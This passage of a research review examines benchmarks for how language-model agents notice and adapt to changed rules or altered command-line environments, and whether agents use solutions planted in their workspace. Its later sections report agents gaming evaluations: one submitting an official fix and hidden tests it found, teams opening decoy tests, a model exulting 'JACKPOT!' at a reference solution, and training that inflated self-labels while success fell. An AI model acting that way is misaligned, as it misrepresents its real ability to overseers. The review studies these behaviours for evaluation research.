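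A cleaner test would hold the amount of evidence constant and vary its content. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly, 2026) did this with search agents on questions the agents had previously answered wrongly. Every agent in the comparison started with a passage that either settled the question or was neutral. The decisive passage raised accuracy by 51.0 points for one model and 22.4 for another. Even with that passage, the second model used up its search budget without answering in 19 of 51 episodes. The equivalent in AdaExploreBench would be to give every agent the same number of query results, drawn from cases like query B for some agents and cases like query A for others.

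### How Change Recognition works

To find out what an agent has learned, Wang and colleagues ask it to list the factors and their directions just before the change and again at the end of the episode. They remove both reports from the agent's record so that the reports can't influence its later choices. Change Recognition is the F1 score from comparing the differences between the two reports with the three actual changes, in which one factor is removed, one is added and one is reversed. A reversal counts only if the agent gave the right direction both times.

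In the original factory episode, rather than the simplified one above, GPT-6 Sol correctly reported all three factors before the change. After the change it asked about two cases that differed only in the output trend. Raising the trend lowered the utility of resequencing from 0.67 to 0.51 and raised the utility of overtime from −0.08 to 0.12, so a higher trend now favored stronger action. The agent nevertheless chose the strongest action for a case with steeply falling output, which earned −0.33 when resequencing would have earned 0.50. At the end it reported the new factor correctly but, despite the evidence of the reversal, still gave the old direction for the trend. It had found two of the three changes and reported no false ones, so its precision was 1, its recall $2/3$ and its Change Recognition 80%.

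The table gives average results for the default version. The third column shows how often the agent's first report named exactly the right factors, regardless of direction.

| Model | Change Recognition | First factors exactly right | Same report before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 63.7% | 43.8% | 12.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 47.6% | 38.3% | 21.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 44.5% | 46.1% | 29.4% |
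| Qwen3.8-27B | 25.9% | 29.1% | 54.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 13.8% | 0.0% | 29.6% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 10.3% | 10.9% | 44.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 10.0% | 21.1% | 65.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.3% | 0.4% | 33.3% |

The two reports were identical in 36.3% of the episodes in which agents completed both. Agents recovered 33.5% of the removals and additions but only 10.8% of the reversals. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that agents find it harder to revise what they believe about a factor than to replace it, as in the factory episode. But part of the gap comes from the scoring. If an agent named any given factor with the right direction 60% of the time, independently in each report, it would get 36% of reversals right and could get up to 60% of removals and additions.

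Change Recognition and accuracy moved in opposite directions when the models were given more evidence. With past cases visible, the seven models' average Change Recognition fell from 22.6% to 20.7%, while accuracy improved. With forced queries, Change Recognition rose to 26.1%, while accuracy fell slightly. Qwen3.8-27B accounts for most of the fall in Change Recognition and about half of the rise, so the averages are weak evidence. They suggest that the large accuracy gains from visible cases came from learning the rules better, not from noticing the change more often.

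### Repeating old queries

An agent can repeat a query from before the change and see whether the answer differs, even if it doesn't understand the rule. Wang and colleagues counted how many old queries each agent repeated after the change. The averages ranged from 0.1 per episode for Gemma-4-12B to 16.0 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

Within a model, episodes with more repeats tended to have higher Change Recognition. The rank correlation was 0.37 after pooling the models, and 0.28 after dividing the number of repeats by the number of distinct queries made before the change. The correlation was strongest for Qwen3.8-27B, at 0.66, and close to zero for the three models with the least accurate choices.

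Across the eight models, the correlation was 0.86 for the number of repeats but only 0.45 after the same division, and a correlation of 0.45 could easily be chance with so few models. A model that asks 60 questions before the change has more to repeat than one that asks three, and has had more opportunity to learn the first rule. The number of repeats therefore partly measures how much a model explores. DeepSeek repeated more queries than Gemini but recognized less of the change, so models also seem to differ in how well they use the answers.

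These results don't establish that repeating queries causes agents to recognize a change, since an agent that already suspects one, perhaps because its rewards have fallen, has a good reason to go back and check. The prompt also tells agents to avoid redundant queries, "such as repeating the same case", and cases with nearly identical values. That is sensible advice while the rule is fixed, but an agent that follows it gives up the simplest test for a change. This instruction may partly explain why agents repeated so few queries.

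### Separating detection from learning

An agent that never learned the first rule can't report how it changed. Suppose an agent reports no factors before the change and then describes the new rule perfectly. Its reports imply three additions, only one of which is real, so its Change Recognition is 33%. Another agent might realize that the rule has changed but fail to work out the new one. If it repeats its old report, it scores zero, just like an agent that noticed nothing.

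This problem affects most of the data, since only 23.8% of first reports across all models named exactly the right factors. Llama-3.1-8B's first report did so in just one of 255 episodes, so its Change Recognition score of 6.3% is almost no evidence of how well it can detect a change.

One solution is to change the rule only after the agent has learned it. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) adapts a psychological test in which the player sorts cards by an unstated rule, such as color or shape. The rule changes only after five correct answers in a row, which an agent is unlikely to achieve by guessing. But agents that learn slowly face fewer changes, and an agent could learn to expect a change after each run of five correct answers.

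Another approach is to leave the test unchanged and select episodes afterward. In *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, Alderete, Benthall and colleagues (2026) gave agents a machine that lights up when the right objects are on it, and changed the rule after a set number of successes. Some agents answered immediately after the success that triggered the change, before they could see any sign of it. Over all episodes, a basic agent was right 87.3% of the time and one with a structured workflow 77.3%. When the agents kept experimenting after the change, they were right 97.5% and 98.7% of the time, respectively. The overall gap came mainly from when the agents stopped experimenting rather than how well they reasoned.

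Wang and colleagues could similarly report Change Recognition for episodes in which the agent's first report was correct. Each model would then be scored on a different set of episodes, probably including more of the easy ones, so they would also need to compare the models on shared episodes.

AdaExploreBench also doesn't measure false alarms. Agents give two reports only in episodes with a change, so the results don't show how often a model's description would have shifted anyway. The benchmark wouldn't penalize an agent that assumed every episode contained a change. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) shows how to add a control. Agents choose among groups of interchangeable tools, and only one group is reliable at any time. Partway through, each run splits into branches in which the reliable group changes or stays the same, so the agent enters every branch with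 the same history. Running AdaExploreBench this way, with two reports in each branch, would show how much of the difference between reports is due to the change.

Ye's results also show why measuring task success can't replace asking directly about the change. When a group that had never worked before became the reliable one, GPT-5.5 still completed 87% of its turns, although only 25% of its calls went to that group. It often called several groups at once, so it could succeed without working out which one had become reliable.

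### Falling rewards as a clue

In CartPole, rewards could stay the same when the physics changed. Wang and colleagues made rewards more informative in AdaExploreBench so that even agents that make few queries could notice the change. They selected the test cases so that the best action changes in half of them, which means an agent that had learned the first rule perfectly would go from eight correct choices per batch to about four. They also explain in the prompt that a marked drop in rewards means the agent's rule is wrong or has changed.

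Failures are a less clear clue for an agent that already makes mistakes. If it normally gets each case right 70% of the time, it will get three or fewer right in about one batch in 17 even when nothing has changed. If an agent chooses almost at random, its accuracy has little room to fall. Among the six models that did clearly better than chance, calibrated accuracy fell by an average of 26.9 points in the first batch after the change. In the last two batches, their accuracy was still 7 to 19 points below its earlier level.

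A high Change Recognition score could therefore come from well-chosen queries or from a fall in rewards that prompted the agent to investigate. Hiding the rewards in one version of the test would distinguish these two causes. Without that comparison, Change Recognition can't be used to measure how well an agent looks for evidence.

### Why the benchmark does not score query quality

Wang and colleagues rely on the four versions of the test to assess query quality, and acknowledge that these give only indirect evidence. They considered measuring quality directly, by how widely an agent's queries spread over the possible cases or how many regions with different best actions the queries covered. They decided against such measures because they can't be compared across families of rules and they favor agents that make many queries.

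For detecting a change, spread matters less than whether a query's answer depends on the change. The evaluator knows both rules, so it could calculate the answer to every query under each rule and count a query as revealing if the two answers differ. In the factory example, queries B and D would be revealing, but A and C would not. The evaluator could then report how many batches pass before the agent's first revealing query, much as Zollicoffer and colleagues start timing when a change becomes observable. It could also report the share of queries that are revealing, to avoid rewarding an agent just for making many queries.

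Rule families would still be hard to compare, because almost any query with a nonzero $T$ reveals the change in the additive example, while many queries under a conjunctive rule reveal nothing. An evaluator could adjust for this by comparing the agent's share of revealing queries with the share among randomly chosen queries under the same pair of rules. Even a revealing query helps the agent detect the change only if the agent knows what the old answer would have been, either because it learned the first rule or because it asked the same question before the change.

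## Seeing and acting on changes in command-line tasks

Unlike an agent in AdaExploreBench, which has to think of a question that exposes the changed rule, an agent at a command line often gets the evidence without asking, because a command that normally works returns an error. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) study what language-model agents do next. Their pipeline, AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection), takes an existing task, such as summarizing log files or repairing a software installation, and alters the computer so that a strategy that used to work fails. The instructions and the standard of success that the automatic tests apply stay the same.

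The change is in place from the agent's first command, and the agent has no memory of the unaltered computer, so it has no nominal data from its own run. It can only compare what it sees with what its training has led it to expect, for example, that it can write to its own working folder.

### How AGNI builds a changed task

GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, does the work at every stage:

1. It attempts the original task eight times. AGNI keeps the task if at least one attempt passes the tests.
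2. It lists assumptions behind the successful strategy that the instructions do not guarantee, such as a writable folder.
3. It proposes changes that would break one of these assumptions. A change can affect what the agent observes, which tools it has, what it may do, or how commands behave.
4. It edits the environment and writes an adapted solution. AGNI keeps the change only if the adapted solution passes and the original reference solution fails.
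5. It attempts the changed task eight times, with no hint of the change. At least one attempt must pass, every passing attempt must show adaptation, and no attempt may try to cheat the tests.

In one task, the agent must start a server in the background and register a model on it. Successful runs had used `nohup`, a command that keeps a program running after the user logs out. On the altered computer, `nohup` fails to launch the server, but the server still launches without it. In one run, GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, read the launch log, identified the obstacle and passed all three tests. In another run, it kept trying launch commands that used `nohup` and failed all three.

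The largest test set has 140 pairs of original and changed tasks from a collection called Endless Terminals. Two others have 118 and 87 pairs. Seven models made five attempts at each task.

### The adaptation gap and the disclosure gain

Singh and colleagues compare success rates in three conditions: the original task ($P_{\text{base}}$), the changed task ($P_{\text{novel}}$), and the changed task with a note that discloses the change ($P_{\text{disc}}$). The note describes exactly what is different but gives no hint of how to deal with it. From these rates they calculate

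$$\Delta_{\text{adapt}} = P_{\text{base}} - P_{\text{novel}}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{disc}} = P_{\text{disc}} - P_{\text{novel}}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\Delta_{\text{disc}}}{\Delta_{\text{adapt}}}.$$

The first is the adaptation gap, the second is the disclosure gain, and $\rho$ is the share of the gap that disclosure recovers.

GPT-5.4-mini solved 94.5% of the original tasks in the largest set and 61.9% of the changed ones, an adaptation gap of 32.6 points. Disclosure recovered 71.7% of the gap on average across the models. At that rate, GPT-5.4-mini would gain $0.717 \times 32.6 \approx 23.4$ points and solve about 85.3% of the changed tasks with disclosure. The share recovered ranged from 59.2% to 82.1% across models, which puts GPT-5.4-mini's actual result between about 81% and 89%.

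The next table gives the results for the largest set. The last column is the adaptation gap as a share of the original success rate.

| Model | Original tasks | Changed tasks | Adaptation gap (points) | Share of success lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 22.5 | 23% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% | 32.6 | 34% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% | 18.0 | 19% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% | 15.1 | 17% |
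| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% | 49.2 | 63% |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% | 36.4 | 51% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% | 23.6% | 40.9 | 63% |
| Average | 84.1% | 53.4% | 30.7 | 37% |

GPT-5.4-mini did better than Kimi-2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the original tasks but over 12 points worse on the changed ones. An agent's success on a familiar computer therefore doesn't reliably predict its success after the computer is altered.

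The gap can also be misleading, because a model that solves nothing has a gap of zero. Singh and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-8B on ordinary command-line tasks. Its success on changed tasks rose from 7.1% to 11.1%, but its gap grew from 29.2 to 45.8 points because it improved much more on the original tasks. When they replaced half of the training tasks with changed ones, success on changed tasks reached 27.6%, with almost no loss on the original tasks.

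A note disclosing the change works as a control because the altered computer is the same with and without it. About 22 points of the average 30.7-point gap come from the agent not knowing about the change in advance. The other 9 or so remain even when the agent knows, which suggests that many changed tasks are harder in themselves.

However, telling an agent about a change in advance does more than detect the change for it. SAIL-ON's red light signaled when a change had happened but not what it was, while AGNI's note also describes the change, before the agent has committed to a strategy. The note also gives the agent more help than the visible past cases that Wang and colleagues supplied, from which the agent had to draw its own conclusions. A vaguer note, stating only that something is unusual, would help separate detection from diagnosis. Adding this vaguer note to the original tasks would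 show whether it helps merely by making agents more careful.

### From encountering a change to getting past it

Singh and colleagues divide an agent's response to a change into stages to find out where runs go wrong. They identify the first stage by matching the agent's commands against a list of affected tools and files, and the last from the task's tests. For the stages in between, they have GPT-5.5 read each run and label it step by step. For the largest set, the table gives the share of runs on changed tasks that reached each stage.

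| Stage | What counts | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interacted | A command touches the changed component | 99.0% | 97.0% |
| Recognized | The agent treats evidence of the change as unexpected | 80.6% | 80.0% |
| Diagnosed | The agent identifies the cause well enough to respond | 78.5% | 55.3% |
| Revised | A different method gets past the obstacle | 77.5% | 47.1% |
| Passed | The result passes the task's tests | 74.5% | 35.5% |

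GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognized changes equally often, but GPT-5.5 succeeded on changed tasks twice as often, so success rates would give a misleading comparison of their detection. As in SAIL-ON, detecting a change did not guarantee a good reaction to it. GPT-5.5 lost about 19 points before recognition and only 3 between recognition and revision. Grok-4.20 lost 20 points before recognition, another 25 because it did not find the cause, and 8 more because it did not get past the obstacle. Better detection would therefore help GPT-5.5 most, while Grok-4.20 would gain more from better diagnosis.

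An attempt counts as a revision only if it works, so the revision figures exclude cases where a model understands the problem and tries a sensible alternative that fails. But Grok-4.20 often didn't try a real alternative. It repeated a failed method, or a trivial variation of one, in 40.7% of runs, compared with 9.8% for GPT-5.5.

Success rates can also overstate how often agents detect changes. In one task, AGNI adds an invisible character to the first line of a script, so that running the script directly fails but running it through `bash` still works. An agent that always types `bash` before a script's name would pass without noticing anything. Grok-4.20's results suggest that something like this happens. Even when it had diagnosed a problem and got past it, it passed the tests only 64% of the time, and without a diagnosis it passed 20% of the time. Runs with a revision can therefore account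 for at most about 30 of the 35.5 percentage points in its success rate. The rest must come from runs in which the judge saw no revision, although the judge may have missed some.

Sometimes an agent fails because it never sees evidence of the change. One task asks for a packaged web service, and a setting on the altered computer makes the finished program crash on startup. In one run, GPT-5.5 built the package, confirmed that the file existed and stopped. The error appeared only when the tests launched the program. If detection were timed from when a change becomes observable, this run could not be used to measure detection, though it would still be evidence that the agent checked its work poorly.

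As in AdaExploreBench, there is no false-alarm rate, because the labels cover only changed tasks. The original tasks would make a good control if the task version were hidden from the judge.

Agents can learn to label their behavior as a response to failure without getting better at handling changes. Singh and colleagues trained a model to tag each command with its purpose, such as "diagnose" or "revise". One version of the training added rewards for trying a new fix after both a failure and one of these tags. The share of failures followed by a diagnosis or revision tag within two commands rose from 31.5% to 88.2%, but success on changed tasks fell from 37.9% to 25.1%.

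### Bias from building the test with GPT-5.5

GPT-5.5 supplied the assumptions, filtered the tasks, judged the runs and was one of the seven models tested, so the changes might have disrupted only its way of working. To check this, Singh and colleagues counted the runs that touched the changed component. Across all models and all three test sets, between 90.7% and 99.0% of runs did. At most 2.7% of successful runs avoided the component.

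This rules out a benchmark full of changes that other models never encounter, but an agent can touch a component without relying on the broken assumption. The agent that types `bash` by habit still touches the altered script, so it would not count as having avoided the change. The shares were nearly the same on the original tasks, at 91.0% to 99.1%, which suggests that the components are often things any solution must use, such as the input files.

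The check also doesn't remove the filter's bias toward GPT-5.5. Suppose there are 100 possible changes, and GPT-5.5 and another model can each handle 60 of them, with 40 in common. If the benchmark keeps only the changes that GPT-5.5 can handle, GPT-5.5 scores 100% and the other model scores 40 out of 60, or 67%, although they are equally good overall. AGNI's filter is less strict because it keeps any task that GPT-5.5 solves at least once in eight attempts, but it still removes tasks that only another model can solve. A task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time will almost certainly be kept, and one that it solves 5% of the time has about a one-in-three chance.

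Other steps probably work against GPT-5.5. AGNI looks for changes that break GPT-5.5's assumptions and discards those that GPT-5.5 gets past without adapting, but it doesn't do the same for other models. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) found a similar effect in language tests. When they removed the questions that were easy for one model, that model usually fell several places in a ranking of 18 models, and it never rose.

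The results show no obvious favoritism toward GPT-5.5. In the largest set, Kimi-2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash both had smaller gaps than GPT-5.5, and Kimi-2.6 had a slightly higher success rate on changed tasks. In the smallest set, GPT-5.5 had the highest success rate and the smallest gap. But two biases that partly cancel would produce much the same results as no bias. A more direct test would be to rebuild the benchmark with Kimi-2.6 in place of GPT-5.5 and see whether the ranking held.

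A language model used as a judge may also be biased. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had three models write texts for translation and then score the translations. Each model ranked itself first on average, and the bias was stronger when a model both wrote the texts and scored the results than when it only wrote them. Translation quality is more a matter of taste than whether a server starts. AGNI's success rates also come from automatic tests, so a biased judge could not change the score of an individual run, but it could change the stage labels. The large difference between GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 in revisions fits their test results, so it is probably real. Test results do not similarly support their nearly identical recognition rates, so a second judge from another company would be a useful check. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their checks cannot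 fully remove biases from using language models to build and evaluate the tasks.

### Solutions that agents find but don't use

AGNI's changes get in the agent's way, whereas Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, place something helpful in the environment, a complete solution to the task. In Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, the solution is a file called `solution.sh` in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, where agents do everyday tasks such as managing email through simulated apps, the help text lists a command that "returns the complete solution to this task".

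The researchers count a solution as discovered if it appears in the output of any command, so a file name in a folder listing is enough. They count it as used if the agent runs any command that refers to it, even one that only opens the file. The ranges below cover three models: gpt-oss-120b from OpenAI, GLM-4.7, and a version of Cohere's Command A Reasoning trained on command-line tasks.

| Benchmark | Runs that discovered the solution | Runs that used it | Success of gpt-oss-120b without and with the solution |
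|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% | 44.5%, 55.9% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% | 45.9%, 46.9% |
| AppWorld | 91–100% | 0.3–6.3% | 40.5%, 43.1% |

Engländer and colleagues conclude that agents lack "environmental curiosity" and ignore most of the solutions they discover, even under the best settings. In Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used 46% of the solutions it discovered, but the other two models used about 63% of theirs (the rate of use divided by the rate of discovery). The much lower rates in the other benchmarks may partly reflect the instructions. The Terminal-Bench prompt told agents to investigate every file they discovered before starting the task. Without either that instruction or a general one to explore, gpt-oss-120b used the solution in 23% of runs instead of 37%. The SWE-Bench prompt didn't tell agents to investigate every file they discovered, and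 it laid out a sequence of steps for fixing the bug.

Adding a dedicated file editor to the basic command line reduced agents' use of the solution in all four SWE-Bench comparisons. For gpt-oss-120b, use fell from 16.0% to 8.4% of runs with the agent program SWE-agent, and from 17.4% to 11.3% with another program, Terminus. Engländer and colleagues suspect that agents with an editor start editing out of habit instead of looking around. A simpler explanation is that agents with an editor needed the solution less. In SWE-agent, the editor raised gpt-oss-120b's success on the unmodified tasks from 5.8% to 50.8%. This explanation fits Terminus less well, because the editor affected success much less there.

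In Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used the solution in 11% of runs at low reasoning effort, 28% at medium and 37% at high. Higher effort also led it to discover the solution more often, but that explains only part of the increase, since the share of discovered solutions that it used rose from 18% to 46%. In SWE-Bench, use rose from 0.8% to 17.4%. In AppWorld, it stayed below 1% at every effort level.

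In AGNI, too, GPT-5.4-mini did better with more effort. Its success on changed tasks rose from 41.5% to 61.9%, and its gap shrank from 44.0 to 32.6 points. But Kimi-2.6 solved fewer changed tasks at high effort than at medium.

### Restraint or inattention?

An agent that leaves a solution alone may have a good reason, rather than a lack of curiosity. Some evaluations would count opening the file as misconduct. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) also places reference solutions in command-line tasks, with a notice asking agents not to explore the folder, and counts using them as cheating. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes an agent that found a software bug's official fix and hidden tests in its workspace and submitted the fix. The paper treats the result as misleading because the agent copied a fix instead of producing one.

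Engländer and colleagues examined runs in which two of the models, gpt-oss-120b and GLM-4.7, discovered a solution but never used it. They looked for signs of deliberate avoidance in what the models wrote after the discovery. GLM-4.7 classified the runs, including its own, and found no case in which an agent suspected a trap. Agents stated a preference for their own approach in at most 4.9% of these runs. In between 50% and 99.6% of the runs, depending on the model and benchmark, the agent never mentioned the solution. The researchers checked 50 classifications by hand and found the supporting evidence correct in each.

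This makes it unlikely that models openly reasoned that they should not use the solution, but it is harder to tell why a model held back when it gave no reason. A model's written reasoning need not include everything that affects its choices, and the judge had no separate category for believing that the solution was off-limits. In Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b mentioned the solution but made no plan to use it in 44.6% of the runs examined, and some of those runs could involve unspoken restraint.

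Changing the file name provides better evidence. When Engländer and colleagues put the solution in a file called `README.md`, gpt-oss-120b opened it in 37.5% of Terminal-Bench runs, almost exactly the rate for `solution.sh`. The name `README.md` gives no sign that the file is an answer key, so an agent that left it unopened can't have been avoiding one. In SWE-Bench, a file name with an instruction to read the file first also made little difference. But the `README.md` test covered only one model, on the benchmark where agents already used the solution fairly often. It doesn't explain why agents almost never used the AppWorld command, whose description made its purpose plain.

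The researchers also interrupted gpt-oss-120b when it first discovered the file and asked whether anything it had seen might be relevant. This raised the share of runs in which it used the file from 37% to 53%. When the instructions told it to run the file, it did so in 95% of runs and its success rate reached 81.7%, so it was clearly able to use the solution. Both results fit inattention, but an agent that had been waiting for permission might respond the same way.

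Other models do look for answers. In *When Agents Coordinate*, Destefanis and Aste (2026) gave programming tasks to teams of eight Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents and left a decoy where the hidden tests would normally be. No prompt mentioned the tests, yet in 80% of 244 runs at least one agent opened the decoy. This result is closer to Engländer and colleagues' than it seems, because a team has eight chances to open the decoy. If the agents acted independently, a rate of about 18% per agent would produce the same result. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, a newer model, Kimi-K3, wrote "JACKPOT!" on finding a reference solution. One run is little evidence of how common this is, but it shows that not all language-model agents are indifferent to a planted solution.

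On balance, inattention explains the Terminal-Bench results better than restraint does, while either could explain the AppWorld results. The contrast with AGNI fits NovGrid's distinction between barriers and shortcuts. A broken `nohup` is a barrier, which forces the agent to respond, while a planted solution is a shortcut, which the agent can ignore. To separate inattention from restraint, an evaluator could plant a shortcut that is clearly legitimate, such as a note from the system's owner that a faster tool is installed and free to use. If agents still ignored it, worry about cheating would be a very unlikely explanation.
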